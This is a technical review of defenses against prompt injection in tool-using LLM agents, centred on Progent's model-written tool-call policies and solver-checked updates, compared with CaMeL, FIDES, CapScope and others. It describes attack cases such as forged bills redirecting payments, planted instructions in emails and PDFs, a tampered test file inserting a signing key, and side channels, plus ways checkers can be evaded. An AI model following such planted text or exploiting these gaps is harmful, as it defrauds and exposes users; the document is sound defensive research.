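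All six models wrote first policies that held attack success to 4.0% or less, so they could evidently write a reasonably secure policy from a trusted request. Revising a policy after reading untrusted text was much harder for some of them. Li and colleagues also found Progent much less secure with GPT-4o mini than with GPT-4o, and they attribute the difference to the difficulty of the job. Progent's policy model has to decide when to change the policy and what the new one should contain, whereas DRIFT's validator mostly answers narrow questions about a single call. Another possible explanation is that the planted text fooled the weaker models. Both explanations may be right, and the test can't separate them.

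Stronger models have come out since, and they would probably do better as policy models. But a policy model may have to run several times per request, so developers have a reason to choose a small, cheap one. Developers who do should test its policy updates separately, because a model that writes a good first policy may still revise it badly.

### The objection to a model that reads hostile text

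The main objection to Progent's updates, raised earlier, is that an attacker can try to manipulate the policy model through the text it reads. The Slack example shows why this is hard to avoid. To permit the web page, the policy model has to act on something the agent found while working, which is also what an attacker who plants an instruction wants it to do.

Progent's second step gives some protection, because planted text can't directly influence a decision made without seeing it. But the calls most likely to pass this step are those that gather information, such as reading email or opening a shared file, and an attacker would hide instructions in their results. The agent model also chose the call's arguments, possibly after reading hostile text at an earlier step. Once the policy model reads the result, the main safeguard in the 2025 design is the warning in the policy model's prompt.

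*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* recommends that a separate model, isolated from the agent, evaluate each policy update. This would be safer than relying on prompts alone, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. To add an account number from an email to the policy, some part of the system has to extract the number and decide whether to trust it. A model can do that only if it sees the email, which exposes it to whatever else the email contains.

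The same paper criticizes Conseca for using one language model to secure another, which it calls an "LM-to-secure-LM" paradox. This criticism seems less damaging to Conseca than to Progent's updates, because Conseca's policy model reads no email bodies or file contents. An attacker has to get into the trusted context before he can influence the model. It can still make mistakes like the loose address pattern, but an attacker can't cause them just by sending a cleverly worded email. The paper's stronger criticism is that a hijacked agent could work out what the policy allows and combine permitted actions to cause harm. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their prototype checks each action separately, so it might allow an agent to flood people's inboxes with individually harmless emails.

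Some newer designs give the model less to decide. *ActGov* (2026) uses a language model only to extract specific facts about a tool call, such as where an argument's value came from. The model chooses each answer from a fixed set, and ordinary code applies the security rules to those answers. A planted instruction therefore cannot rewrite a rule, although a wrong answer about where an account number came from could still let a bad payment through.

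Shi and colleagues conceded in 2025 that a system can't be universal, fully autonomous and formally guaranteed at once. The hand-written ban on DeleteDB is guaranteed, but it covers only one kind of harm in one kind of agent. Progent with model-written updates can handle almost any request without human help, but nothing guarantees that an update will be safe. In the revised version, Shi and colleagues give up some autonomy to regain part of the guarantee. A solver identifies updates that would permit new calls, and those updates require approval.

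## The case for checking every model-written change with a solver

In the May 2026 revision of Progent, the policy model only proposes updates. A solver compares each proposal with the current policy. Progent immediately applies updates that narrow the policy, but an update that expands it takes effect only if an approver, either a person or a fixed setting, accepts it.

Judging whether an agent should be able to open a certain web page takes some understanding of the task, but ordinary software can tell whether one policy permits more than another by comparing only the two policies. It doesn't need to read the email or document that prompted the change. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) favor deterministic checks of this kind where possible.

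### How a solver compares two policies

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a logical formula with unknowns and looks for values that make it true. Given "x is a whole number, x > 3 and x < 5," it finds x = 4. Given "x > 3 and x < 2," it proves that no value works. It can also handle formulas about text and lists, both of which appear in tool calls. Progent uses Z3, a solver developed at Microsoft Research.

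To state the comparison exactly, let P(c) be what the checker returns when it applies policy P to a tool call c. It returns c unchanged if the policy permits the call, and the fallback if it doesn't. The set of calls that P permits is then

A(P) = { c | P(c) = c }

An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. An update that leaves the set of permitted calls unchanged counts as a narrowing.

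These sets are usually infinite, since the body of an email can be any text, so no program can compare them by listing their members. But an agent has a limited number of tools, and Progent can check them one at a time. For each tool t, the rules in P reduce to a formula over the tool's arguments v:

Φₜ(v) = (no forbid rule for t matches v) and (at least one allow rule for t matches v)

If Φ′ₜ is the corresponding formula for P′, the update is a narrowing when, for every tool t and all arguments v,

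Φ′ₜ(v) ⇒ Φₜ(v)

A solver can check whether an update is a narrowing by searching for arguments that make Φ′ₜ true and Φₜ false. Such arguments describe a call that the update would newly permit. If the solver proves that none exist for any tool, the update is a narrowing.

Suppose the old policy lets the agent send Slack messages only to Alice, and the new one only to Bob. Each permits one recipient, so counting permissions would show no change. The solver looks for a recipient r such that r = "bob" and r ≠ "alice". It finds "bob", so Progent treats the update as an expansion, which requires approval. Approval is required even when the agent trades a dangerous permission for a milder one, such as sending money for reading a public web page, though that trade would make most agents safer.

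An update can also combine a useful restriction with a new permission. In Shi and colleagues' algorithm, Progent accepts or refuses the whole update, so refusing the permission also discards the restriction. A system could avoid this by applying the restriction immediately and asking only about the permission.

The solver compares what policies mean, so the wording of a change makes no difference. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a prohibition can grant access, just as adding a permission does. A simpler check that looked only for new allow rules would miss the deletion.

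Comparing policies by meaning is older than AI agents. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) cites Margrave, a 2005 tool that computes how two versions of an access policy differ in effect. Progent applies the idea to rules that a language model rewrites during a task.

### An example with email and Slack

Shi and colleagues illustrate the process with an agent that uses email and Slack and starts under a policy P₁. The policy model proposes P₂, which adds tools that P₁ doesn't permit. This is an expansion, so it needs approval. The model then proposes P₃, which limits the recipient of Slack messages to alice. P₃ permits nothing new, so Progent applies it automatically.

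At the fourth step, the agent tries to call send_email. The policy doesn't permit the call, so the checker returns an error message that gives the reason and reminds the agent of the user's task. The agent carries on and completes the task at the fifth step. The set of permitted calls doesn't change during these last steps, so after the one approval

A(P₂) ⊇ A(P₃) = A(P₄) = A(P₅)

That approval matters because the agent could have sent Slack messages to people other than Alice between P₂ and P₃. The solver identifies P₂ as an expansion, but the approver has to decide whether the new tools are acceptable without knowing how tightly a later update will restrict them.

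### Monotonic confinement

Shi and colleagues call their guarantee monotonic confinement, which means that the set of calls available to the agent can't grow without approval. The proof is short. Let P⁽⁰⁾ be the policy in force after the latest approval, or the first policy if there hasn't been one, and let P⁽¹⁾, P⁽²⁾ and so on be the policies that follow. Progent applies an update automatically only if it is a narrowing, and refusing an update leaves the policy as it was. Each set of permitted calls therefore lies inside the one before:

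A(P⁽⁰⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽¹⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽²⁾) ⊇ …

It follows that no policy in the chain permits a call that P⁽⁰⁾ refuses.

The proof requires no assumptions about the policy model. Even if an attacker dictated every proposal, the chain would still hold until someone approved an expansion. This improves on the prompt warning in the 2025 version. A weak policy model may still follow a planted instruction to add the attacker's address, but if the current policy excludes that address, the change now triggers a request for approval.

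Fei and colleagues show that a check of this kind can't be any looser without losing the guarantee. They studied which policy changes a program can safely accept from a party that isn't fully trusted, such as a plugin that answers permission prompts. They proved that a program with access only to the current policy and the proposed change is safe exactly when every change it accepts leaves all currently forbidden actions forbidden, which is Progent's narrowing test. The rule must be this strict because such a program can't distinguish the current policy from one the user has just set up, so any call it newly permits might be one the user meant to forbid.

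They also proved that a program can accept more changes if it records who wrote each restriction, because each party can then remove its own. In Progent, this would let the policy model undo an earlier narrowing without approval, as long as the result stayed within the last approved policy. That would help when the model had restricted something by mistake, but planted text could also get the model to reopen the recipient field after an update had limited a payment to Apple's account. Progent's stricter comparison with the current policy therefore seems better against this threat.

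Shi and colleagues claim that neither Conseca nor DRIFT can provide monotonic confinement. This seems right for DRIFT, whose validator is a language model that can add calls to the plan. But the Conseca prototype never changes a policy after writing it, so its permissions can't grow. The solver's advantage over a fixed policy is that it allows safe updates.

A system can also prevent a change from expanding permissions through the way it combines rules. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a design in which the owner's rules determine what can be permitted, and rules added for a particular stage can only restrict it further. This design needs no solver to compare policies, but the added rules could never give the Slack agent access to a web page it discovers it needs.

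### What the guarantee leaves open

Monotonic confinement compares each policy with an earlier one, so it does not ensure that the first policy was tight. If the first policy lets the agent pay anyone, all later policies may too. In *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with Restricter*, Wu, Jenkins and colleagues treat tightening a loose policy as a problem in its own right, and they describe writing a least-privilege policy as a challenge even for experienced administrators.

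An update that narrows the policy can also be wrong. In the Apple payment, if the policy still allows any recipient, a forged invoice might lead the policy model to limit transfers to the thief's account. Progent applies this update without anyone's approval because it permits no new call, but the agent can then pay only the thief.

The guarantee also restarts whenever someone approves an expansion. Once someone accepts P₂, Progent compares later proposals with P₂ or its successors, no longer with P₁. Over a long task, several small approvals could add up to a set of permissions that the user would have refused if shown it all at once. *AgentBetta* (2026) describes an agent whose expansions must stay within a limit set from outside, which bounds the total. In Progent, a hand-written prohibition such as the ban on DeleteDB can also limit the total, but it blocks only the harms that the developer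 thought to prohibit.

These approvals also matter to anyone investigating an incident later, because they are the points where the agent's authority can grow. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study which found that existing agent logs rarely included approvals. A company using Progent should therefore record each approval, along with the policy before and after it.

Another gap is that A(P) lists which calls are permitted but not how many times the agent may make them. A rule that permits a message to Alice also permits a hundred such messages. Agenra, a language by Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, adds usage limits. In one of their examples, an agent should send a report to Alice once. Raising that limit to two would let the agent send the report twice, but a comparison of permitted calls would find no expansion because the change permits no new kind of call.

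Adding usage limits to Progent would make its comparisons harder, because widening a permission can then block useful work. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, and the agent can no longer delete B. Their system therefore checks separately whether a revision is safe and whether it still allows the work the old policy allowed.

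Finally, the solver compares policies on the assumption that the tools stay the same. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies tools published through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. In one release of a server called Desktop Commander, the tool for running commands took two arguments, the command and a time limit. The next release added a third argument that selects the shell (the program that interprets the command).

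If a Progent rule restricted only the command, the same rule would now permit calls with any shell. The solver would have nothing to check, because nobody would have proposed a policy update. In 604 releases of 39 public servers, Ameur and colleagues found 580 tool changes that kept every old call valid. At least 76 of them added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data, or how it runs.

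### When the solver can't decide

A solver checking a formula has three possible outcomes. It may find values that satisfy the formula, prove that none exist, or return "unknown", for example because it ran out of time. Shi and colleagues' algorithm has only two branches. It applies the update if the narrowing condition holds and otherwise asks for approval. An undecided case should therefore go to the approver.

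If the solver times out, the outcome depends on how the software interprets the result. A program that treats an update as an expansion only when the solver finds a counterexample would silently approve the update after a timeout. Developers who want to rely on Progent's public code should first test how it handles timeouts.

Undecided cases are probably rare when a rule compares a recipient with a short list of names. Complicated text patterns are harder to check. Fei and colleagues proved that checking whether the remaining prohibitions still cover a deleted one is quick if the patterns use one kind of wildcard, but coNP-hard if they use two or more kinds, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Progent's patterns are regular expressions, which can express all of those wildcards and more. The way a formula is written also affects whether Z3 can solve it. *Z3 Internals (Draft)*,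 a guide by Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, is partly meant to help users choose forms that Z3 is more likely to solve.

A wrong answer from the solver would be worse than no answer. Progent stores its policies in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing permitted data. One library checks tool calls against these policies, while the solver, Z3, compares the policies with each other. The guarantee holds only if the library and Z3 interpret every rule the same way. In JSON Schema, a text pattern matches if it occurs anywhere in a value, unless the pattern marks the value's start and end. If an update removed those marks from a pattern for Alice's address, the library would start accepting longer addresses that contain hers. But if the translation into Z3 required every pattern to match the whole value, the old and new patterns would be equivalent in Z3, and the update would pass as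 a narrowing.

Ameur and colleagues show that this kind of software can make such errors. They generated pairs of small schemas and compared them exactly by listing the possible values. In 314 pairs, the new schema accepted something the old one refused, and a standard comparison library wrongly passed 37 of these. Most of the errors came from true-or-false fields, where the library could treat a field that allowed both values as no wider than one restricted to a single value. Progent uses a different tool, so its error rate may be much lower, but the same kind of test would be a good way to measure it.

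Comparing JSON Schemas is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can correctly compare every possible pair. When Ameur and colleagues' system can't decide, it asks the user. This is the safe choice, but it leads to unnecessary requests. In a test on artificial examples, the system asked for approval of 123 of the 270 changes that added no authority.

### Who approves the expansions

Progent can send policy expansions to a person for approval, accept or reject them all, or accept them automatically for some tools and request approval for the rest. Shi and colleagues compared four settings on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent model and the policy model.

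| Setting | What happens to the policy | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | There is no policy | 39.9% |
| No updates | The first policy stays in force | 2.5% |
| Deny all | Progent applies narrowings and refuses expansions | Slightly under 1.0% |
| Approve all | Progent applies every update | 1.0% |
| Human review | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The first policy, written from the user's request alone, provides most of the protection. Narrowing the policy later probably accounts for most of the further improvement, since attack success fell even when Progent refused every expansion. The differences are small. The drop from 2.5% to 1.0% is about nine attacks if the test used about as many cases as AgentDojo's original 629. Denying all expansions gave nearly the same result as approving them all, so this test is weak evidence for the value of the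 solver. The results may be close partly because the benchmark's standard attacks target the agent model and don't ask for a policy change.

Progent's headline results, including the 1.0% on AgentDojo and the fall from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, come from the approve-all setting. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a user with little security awareness who accepts every request, which is a reasonable worst case for the approver. But the solver had no influence on these results, because Progent applied every update, whether it narrowed or expanded the policy.

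A comparison with the 2025 results supports the same conclusion. With GPT-4o in both roles and no updates, attack success fell from 3.8% to 2.5% between the two versions. A solver has nothing to compare when there are no updates, so at least part of the improvement must have another cause, such as different prompts or test cases.

Yin (2026) argues in *The Same Zero* that two defenses with the same attack success rate can offer very different guarantees. Yin rates Progent's monotonic confinement as backed by a theorem, but its check on individual calls as only a set of written rules. When Progent approves every expansion automatically, users get the protection of the rules but not the theorem's guarantee.

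The 0% for human review depends on an unusually capable reviewer. Shi and colleagues assumed a person with strong security awareness who would never allow a sensitive tool such as send_money without restricting the recipient, and would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. Real users may not be this careful, and even a careful user may not know that an address belongs to an attacker. The assumed reviewer also removed unsuitable rules from the first policy, so the result doesn't show how much protection came from reviewing the expansions.

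The approver's workload may be light, since Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of policy updates were expansions. However, they count an update that leaves the set of permitted calls unchanged as a narrowing, so expansions could be a larger share of the updates that changed the set. The number of approval requests per task would measure the workload better. In the main AgentDojo tests, a generic policy also allowed all non-sensitive tools that only read data, which probably reduced the need for expansions.

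A stricter reviewer would probably face more approval requests. If she removed the unrestricted send_money rule from the first policy, adding Apple's account number later would expand the policy instead of narrowing it, so Progent would have to request her approval.

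## The case that rules on tool calls are not enough

Progent's checker receives the name of a tool and the arguments of a call, but no information about where those arguments came from or what the agent was reading when it chose them. Critics of this design mostly accept that it can stop a hijacked agent from using tools the task doesn't need, but they object that many attacks work without such tools.

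### Attacks that a tool-call rule can't catch

Some harm comes through calls that the policy has to permit. When an agent writes an email, a rule can fix the recipient but has to leave the body open, so an attacker can get a phishing link into a message from someone the recipient trusts. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) tested IntentFlow, a system that strictly checks every argument that decides where a call goes. It stopped 176 of 200 simulated attacks. The 24 that succeeded all changed the call's content: the subject of an email, the description of a calendar event or the contents of a file.

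The product page mentioned earlier, which steers a shopping agent toward one seller, gets through for the same reason.

Other attacks need no harmful tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a PDF with a line, disguised as a system message, that tells the reader to forward the file to an outside address. An agent that summarizes the PDF may repeat the line, and the user may obey it. Narisetty and colleagues expect this problem to grow as people act on more text written by agents.

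The remaining gap is that these rules don't track where a tool call's arguments come from. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from untrusted values. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient.

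Progent can handle that case because the boss's address is in the request and the policy can name it. When the request doesn't contain an argument's value, Progent's rules can only compare it with fixed values and patterns. They can't require an address to come from the user's contacts unless someone adds code that copies the contacts into the policy.

### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a user asks her agent to pay December's electricity bill, which is in a shared file, and an attacker has replaced the account number in the file with his own. The agent needs send_money to make the payment the user wants, and only the account number is wrong.

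Progent would allow this payment. As with the forged invoice described earlier, its policy model may even change the rules to allow payments only to the attacker's account, and that change needs no approval.

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind released in 2025, tracks where each value came from. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it. For the electricity bill, the program might look like this:

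```
bill = read_file("december-bill.txt")
account = ask_isolated_model("Find the account number", bill)
amount = ask_isolated_model("Find the amount due", bill)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=amount)
```

Ordinary software runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. The account number comes from the bill, so its tags show that its source is an untrusted file. A policy can require the user to approve the payment before send_money runs, unless the recipient comes from a trusted source.

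The tags fix a weakness in an earlier design. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models this way, but without tags. Hostile text can't change the plan in that design, because the planning model never reads it. But the text can still make the second model return the wrong account number, which the plan then uses.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that puts two labels on every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. For example, if Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read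 a summary of both.

Before each tool call, FIDES can check the labels on the arguments and on the decision to make the call. To keep that decision trusted, it hides untrusted tool results in variables, which the planning model can pass to another tool without reading.

FIDES blocks a payment to an attacker if a rule requires the recipient to be trusted, but might not block it otherwise. Costa and colleagues say the policies in their AgentDojo tests do not check tool arguments. Such policies can stop hostile text from determining which tool the agent calls, but a wrong account number could still reach send_money inside a variable, as in Willison's earlier design.

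The table shows how each design would handle the payment, depending on where the account number came from.

| Source of the account number | Progent with automatic updates | CaMeL | FIDES, if the recipient must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| A trusted lookup | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| A genuine bill in the file | Pays | Asks the user | Blocks the payment |
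| A forged bill in the file | Pays the attacker | Asks the user | Blocks the payment |

CaMeL and FIDES treat the genuine and forged bills alike because both came from the same untrusted file. They can prevent the theft only by also interrupting a payment the user wanted. If CaMeL asks her to approve the account number, she has to check it against something she trusts, perhaps last month's bill.

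Fan and colleagues criticize CaMeL and the system by Costa and colleagues for making a single decision about a whole call. This criticism seems overstated, because Costa and colleagues describe a rule for messages that requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text in the body, and Willison's account of CaMeL includes a similar rule for email.

### What origin tracking costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, while an undefended agent solved 84%. They also report that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, and that CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL solved 67% of tasks, a figure that probably comes from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.

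Other researchers have found a much larger loss in completed tasks. Fan and colleagues built a system called PACT, which gives each argument of a tool call a role, such as target, command or content, and sets a trust requirement for each role. With the three strongest models they tested, PACT stopped every AgentDojo attack and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. CaMeL therefore completed fewer than 40% of tasks, so the seven-point loss in its developers' test may be close to a best case.

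FIDES stopped every real attack in Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, but it also kept the agent from completing many tasks. With GPT-4o, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 98.8% for an undefended agent to 52.5%, and the share of Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 47.6%. Many of the lost banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Hiding untrusted data in variables limited the loss, since an agent with the same policy but no variables completed only 20.0% of the Slack tasks.

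*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to FIDES, objects to comparisons of this kind. It argues that in practice people approve an undefended agent's consequential actions, so a fair test should also count approvals. The planning model in the paper's agent, Prudentia, receives information about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. The argument for counting approvals is reasonable, although it matters less for users who have already turned them off.

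Neither system stops every leak. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system. A side channel reveals information through a program's behavior, even if the program never sends it directly. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times. Each fetch is permitted, but anyone who can see the server's logs can count the fetches and learn the number. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition can also reveal something about the secret.

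FIDES has the same gap, because its guarantee covers only direct flows of data. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee, but it would have required banning almost all calls with publicly visible effects once the agent had called a tool that might read secret data.

Origin tracking also requires changes to the agent. Narisetty and colleagues note that developers have to rewrite an agent to use CaMeL and adopt a new planner to use FIDES. They also have to write policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users must specify and maintain these. Willison, who has spent two decades in application security, is "deeply nervous" about that requirement. Tallam and Miller point out that each tool in CaMeL has its own policy, written as a Python function, so a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

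Someone must also decide which sources to trust. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES, as deployed, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying access by default. Automatic labeling isn't yet reliable either. On 20 real tools, PACT correctly identified the origin of arguments 77.4% of the time.

### Wrong values from trusted sources

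A value can come from a trusted source and still be wrong. Ameur and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send a summary to her manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A rule that checks only a value's origin accepts the address because the directory is trusted. This mistake can happen without an attacker, for instance when the directory is out of date.

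Ameur and colleagues built 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from trusted material. Checking only where a value came from stopped none of them. A simplified version of Progent stopped 11. A simplified version of CaMeL stopped all 50 but also refused 16 of 50 legitimate tasks. IntentFlow, which checks both a value's origin and whether it matches the user's request, stopped all 50 without refusing any legitimate task.

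The simplified versions left out the language models that the originals use, so these results can't be used to rank the systems. IntentFlow also received a correct statement of what the user wanted, which a real system would have to infer from the request. But the test supports the idea behind Progent's task policies, that a checker needs information about what the user asked for. In the main test of 200 attacks, origin checks accounted for at most 16 of IntentFlow's blocks.

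### One policy for several agents

Two other papers from 2026 accept checking tool calls but argue that existing systems grant permissions too broadly. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) studies coding agents that divide their work. An orchestrator might ask one sub-agent, the runner, to run the tests and another, the patcher, to edit the source code. If all the agents share one policy for the task, that policy has to permit edits to the source code, so the runner can make them too.

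In Bouras and colleagues' example, an attacker has tampered with a test file so that the test results include a fake notice that a signing key has changed, with a new key to put in the source code. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge login tokens. The runner reads the notice, and the shared policy lets it insert the new key.

Bouras and colleagues' system, CapScope, sets the maximum permissions for the task before any agent reads the contents of the project's files. It then gives each sub-agent only those it needs. The runner can run the tests but can't edit the source code, so following the notice has no effect.

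They tested four arrangements on five small bug-fixing tasks, with 75 runs each. The agents used qwen3.5-flash, a small, fast model.

| Arrangement | Runs in which the attack took effect | Bugs fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
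| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

Dividing the permissions cut successful attacks from 33 to 3 without reducing the number of bugs fixed, though the runs took much longer. All three remaining attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the agent loads automatically.

The tests didn't include Progent, but the single task policy resembles Progent's first policy without updates. A developer could probably give each sub-agent its own Progent policy, so the result is a strong argument against sharing one policy among sub-agents but a weaker one against Progent's way of checking calls. In both CapScope and Progent, permission to run a test command also covers whatever that command does, which may include running hostile code from the project.

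### Permissions that outlast their use

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is about when a permission should end. Suppose a coding agent is adding a timeout setting to one file and briefly needs to edit a second. Once the tests pass, it no longer needs access to the second file. If the permission stays in force, an attacker can still exploit it through hostile text that the agent reads later.

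Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, grants permissions for a step of a task and withdraws them when a specified event, such as a passing test, ends that step. In his tests, the agent tried ten times to reuse a permission after its step had ended, and PORTICO refused every time. A comparison system with the same permissions but no way to withdraw them allowed all ten attempts. The result confirms that the mechanism works, but the comparison system was bound to fail. The test doesn't show how often attackers would benefit from leftover permissions in practice.

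Progent could withdraw a permission without asking anyone, because this narrows the policy. But Shi and colleagues have the policy model skip updates after calls such as writing a file or sending an email, and the agent often no longer needs the permission after such a call. PORTICO avoids this problem, but someone has to write a contract for each task that states which permissions the agent may request and what ends them.

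### "Do what this email says"

In the opening example of Willison's 2023 post, a user asks an imaginary assistant to update a to-do list with the action items from Julia's latest email. Requests that hand over more control, such as "do what this email says," are harder for all of these systems because the email's author chooses the actions.

In the email and Slack example from the revised Progent paper, the user makes a request of this kind by asking the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email, so the agent needs approval to use the tools the tasks require. The solver can't determine whether Alice's tasks are legitimate.

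In CaMeL, as Kolluri and colleagues describe it, the plan can't depend on what the tools return, so the agent can't carry out tasks it finds in an email. FIDES can let the planning model read the email, but then treats the model's later decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential calls. Alternatively, an isolated model can read the email and choose from a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message. This works for a meeting request, but probably not for an open-ended to-do list.

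Kolluri and colleagues suggest asking the user to endorse the email itself. If the email contains ten tasks, she makes one decision instead of ten. This saves effort but makes a mistake more serious, because a user who skims the email and misses a hidden eleventh task has approved that one too.

Ma, Li and colleagues (*AutoDojo*, 2026) measured how the risk changes with how much a user delegates. They sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups. In the first, the user gives every detail, such as the new address when asking for a change of address. In the second, the user names the action but leaves details to outside text, as in "pay the bill in this file." In the third and most open-ended group, the user leaves the action itself to outside text, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list at this web address."

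AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o mini with no defense 87.5% of the time when the request left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. The corresponding rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 83.3%, 54.6% and 36.2%.

Filters that look for hostile instructions don't solve this problem. The filter PIGuard blocked all the standard attacks, but when Ma and colleagues adapted their attacks, 54.2% succeeded on tasks that left the action open and 17.3% on fully specified tasks. If the user has told the agent to follow a document, an attacker can write their goal as an ordinary item in it, with nothing suspicious for a filter to find.

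Progent, DRIFT and a newer system called ROPE were exceptions, with attack success of 11% or less in every group. Ma and colleagues explain that Progent and DRIFT permit only tools that read data for many of the most open-ended tasks. This blocks the attacker's action, but it also blocks any item on the user's to-do list that requires changing data, unless the system later adds the necessary tools.

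Narisetty and colleagues call tasks of this kind the deepest open problem in the field. Researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere have proposed accepting the limit. Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that they deliberately design agents that cannot solve arbitrary tasks.

### Training the model instead

These hard cases are also the best argument for training the model to resist attacks. A well-trained model, like a careful assistant, might notice that the account number on the electricity bill differs from last month's, or that one task in Alice's email is out of character. A rule about tool calls can't make these judgments. Training could also protect the text that an agent shows its user, and nobody would have to write a policy.

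Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defense, and that model is no longer new.

But determined attackers succeed much more often than standard attacks do. Narisetty and colleagues collected results on StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train a model to separate instructions from data. Attacks optimized against the trained models succeeded at least 80% of the time against StruQ, and 46% and 88% of the time in two tests of SecAlign. Those attacks used the models' internal workings, which outsiders can't see in a commercial model. However, in the tests by Nasr and colleagues described earlier, human attackers eventually got past every defense. OpenAI also considers it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

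Narisetty and colleagues build security tools based on checks outside the model, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. Willison reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that in security, a defense that stops 99% of attacks is a failure because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. By that standard, Progent's 1.0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is also a failure.

Shi and colleagues reply that Progent is easy to add and can work alongside other defenses. Developers can include it as a library, or users can send the agent's traffic through a proxy without changing its code. Either way, the agent can run on a model trained to resist attacks. Running Progent may involve more overhead than installing it, though. In Narisetty and colleagues' tests with a small model, agents with Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

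Origin tracking is harder to add in the same way. A proxy can record what goes into and comes out of each tool, but not how the model turned a document into an argument. Narisetty and colleagues leave open whether a proxy could track origins reliably without access to the model. IntentFlow, which also sits between an unmodified agent and its tools, partly addresses this by searching the documents the agent has retrieved for text that matches each argument. This should work for the electricity bill, where the agent copies the account number from the file, but is less likely to work when the model has reworded or combined what it read.

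## How many attacks the rules stop

Progent's rules stop nearly all the standard attacks in the two benchmarks its developers use. In the main tests of the revised system, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write its policies, and they accepted every expansion the policy model proposed. In AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and 1.0% against the agent with Progent. The corresponding figures for ASB were 70.3% and 3.9%.

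On AgentDojo, people wrote the part of the policy that allowed read-only tools for every task, because agents often need them to gather information, and the policy model wrote the rest. ASB had no hand-written rules, so the 3.9% is the result of policies that a language model wrote without human help.

Shi and colleagues also changed AgentDojo by excluding two travel attacks and rescoring one Slack test by hand. Such changes can be reasonable, since automatic scoring sometimes makes mistakes, but they make the results harder to compare with other people's. Travel was Progent's weakest setting in 2025, with 8 of the 14 successful attacks, so the exclusions may explain part of the improvement from 2.2% that year to 1.0% in the revised paper. They can't explain much of the drop from 39.9%, because the undefended agent was about as vulnerable in both versions of the test.

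### Why some attacks got through

The successful attacks on ASB mostly relied on the hostile tools mentioned earlier, whose names and descriptions resemble those of legitimate ones. Conditions on arguments don't help here, because the attacker's goal is to get the agent to call the hostile tool at all.

The attack's wording seems to have made little difference. In the 2025 tests, between 6.75% and 7.75% of attacks got past the model-written rules under each of ASB's five templates. If persuasive text had caused the failures, the rates would probably have varied more between templates.

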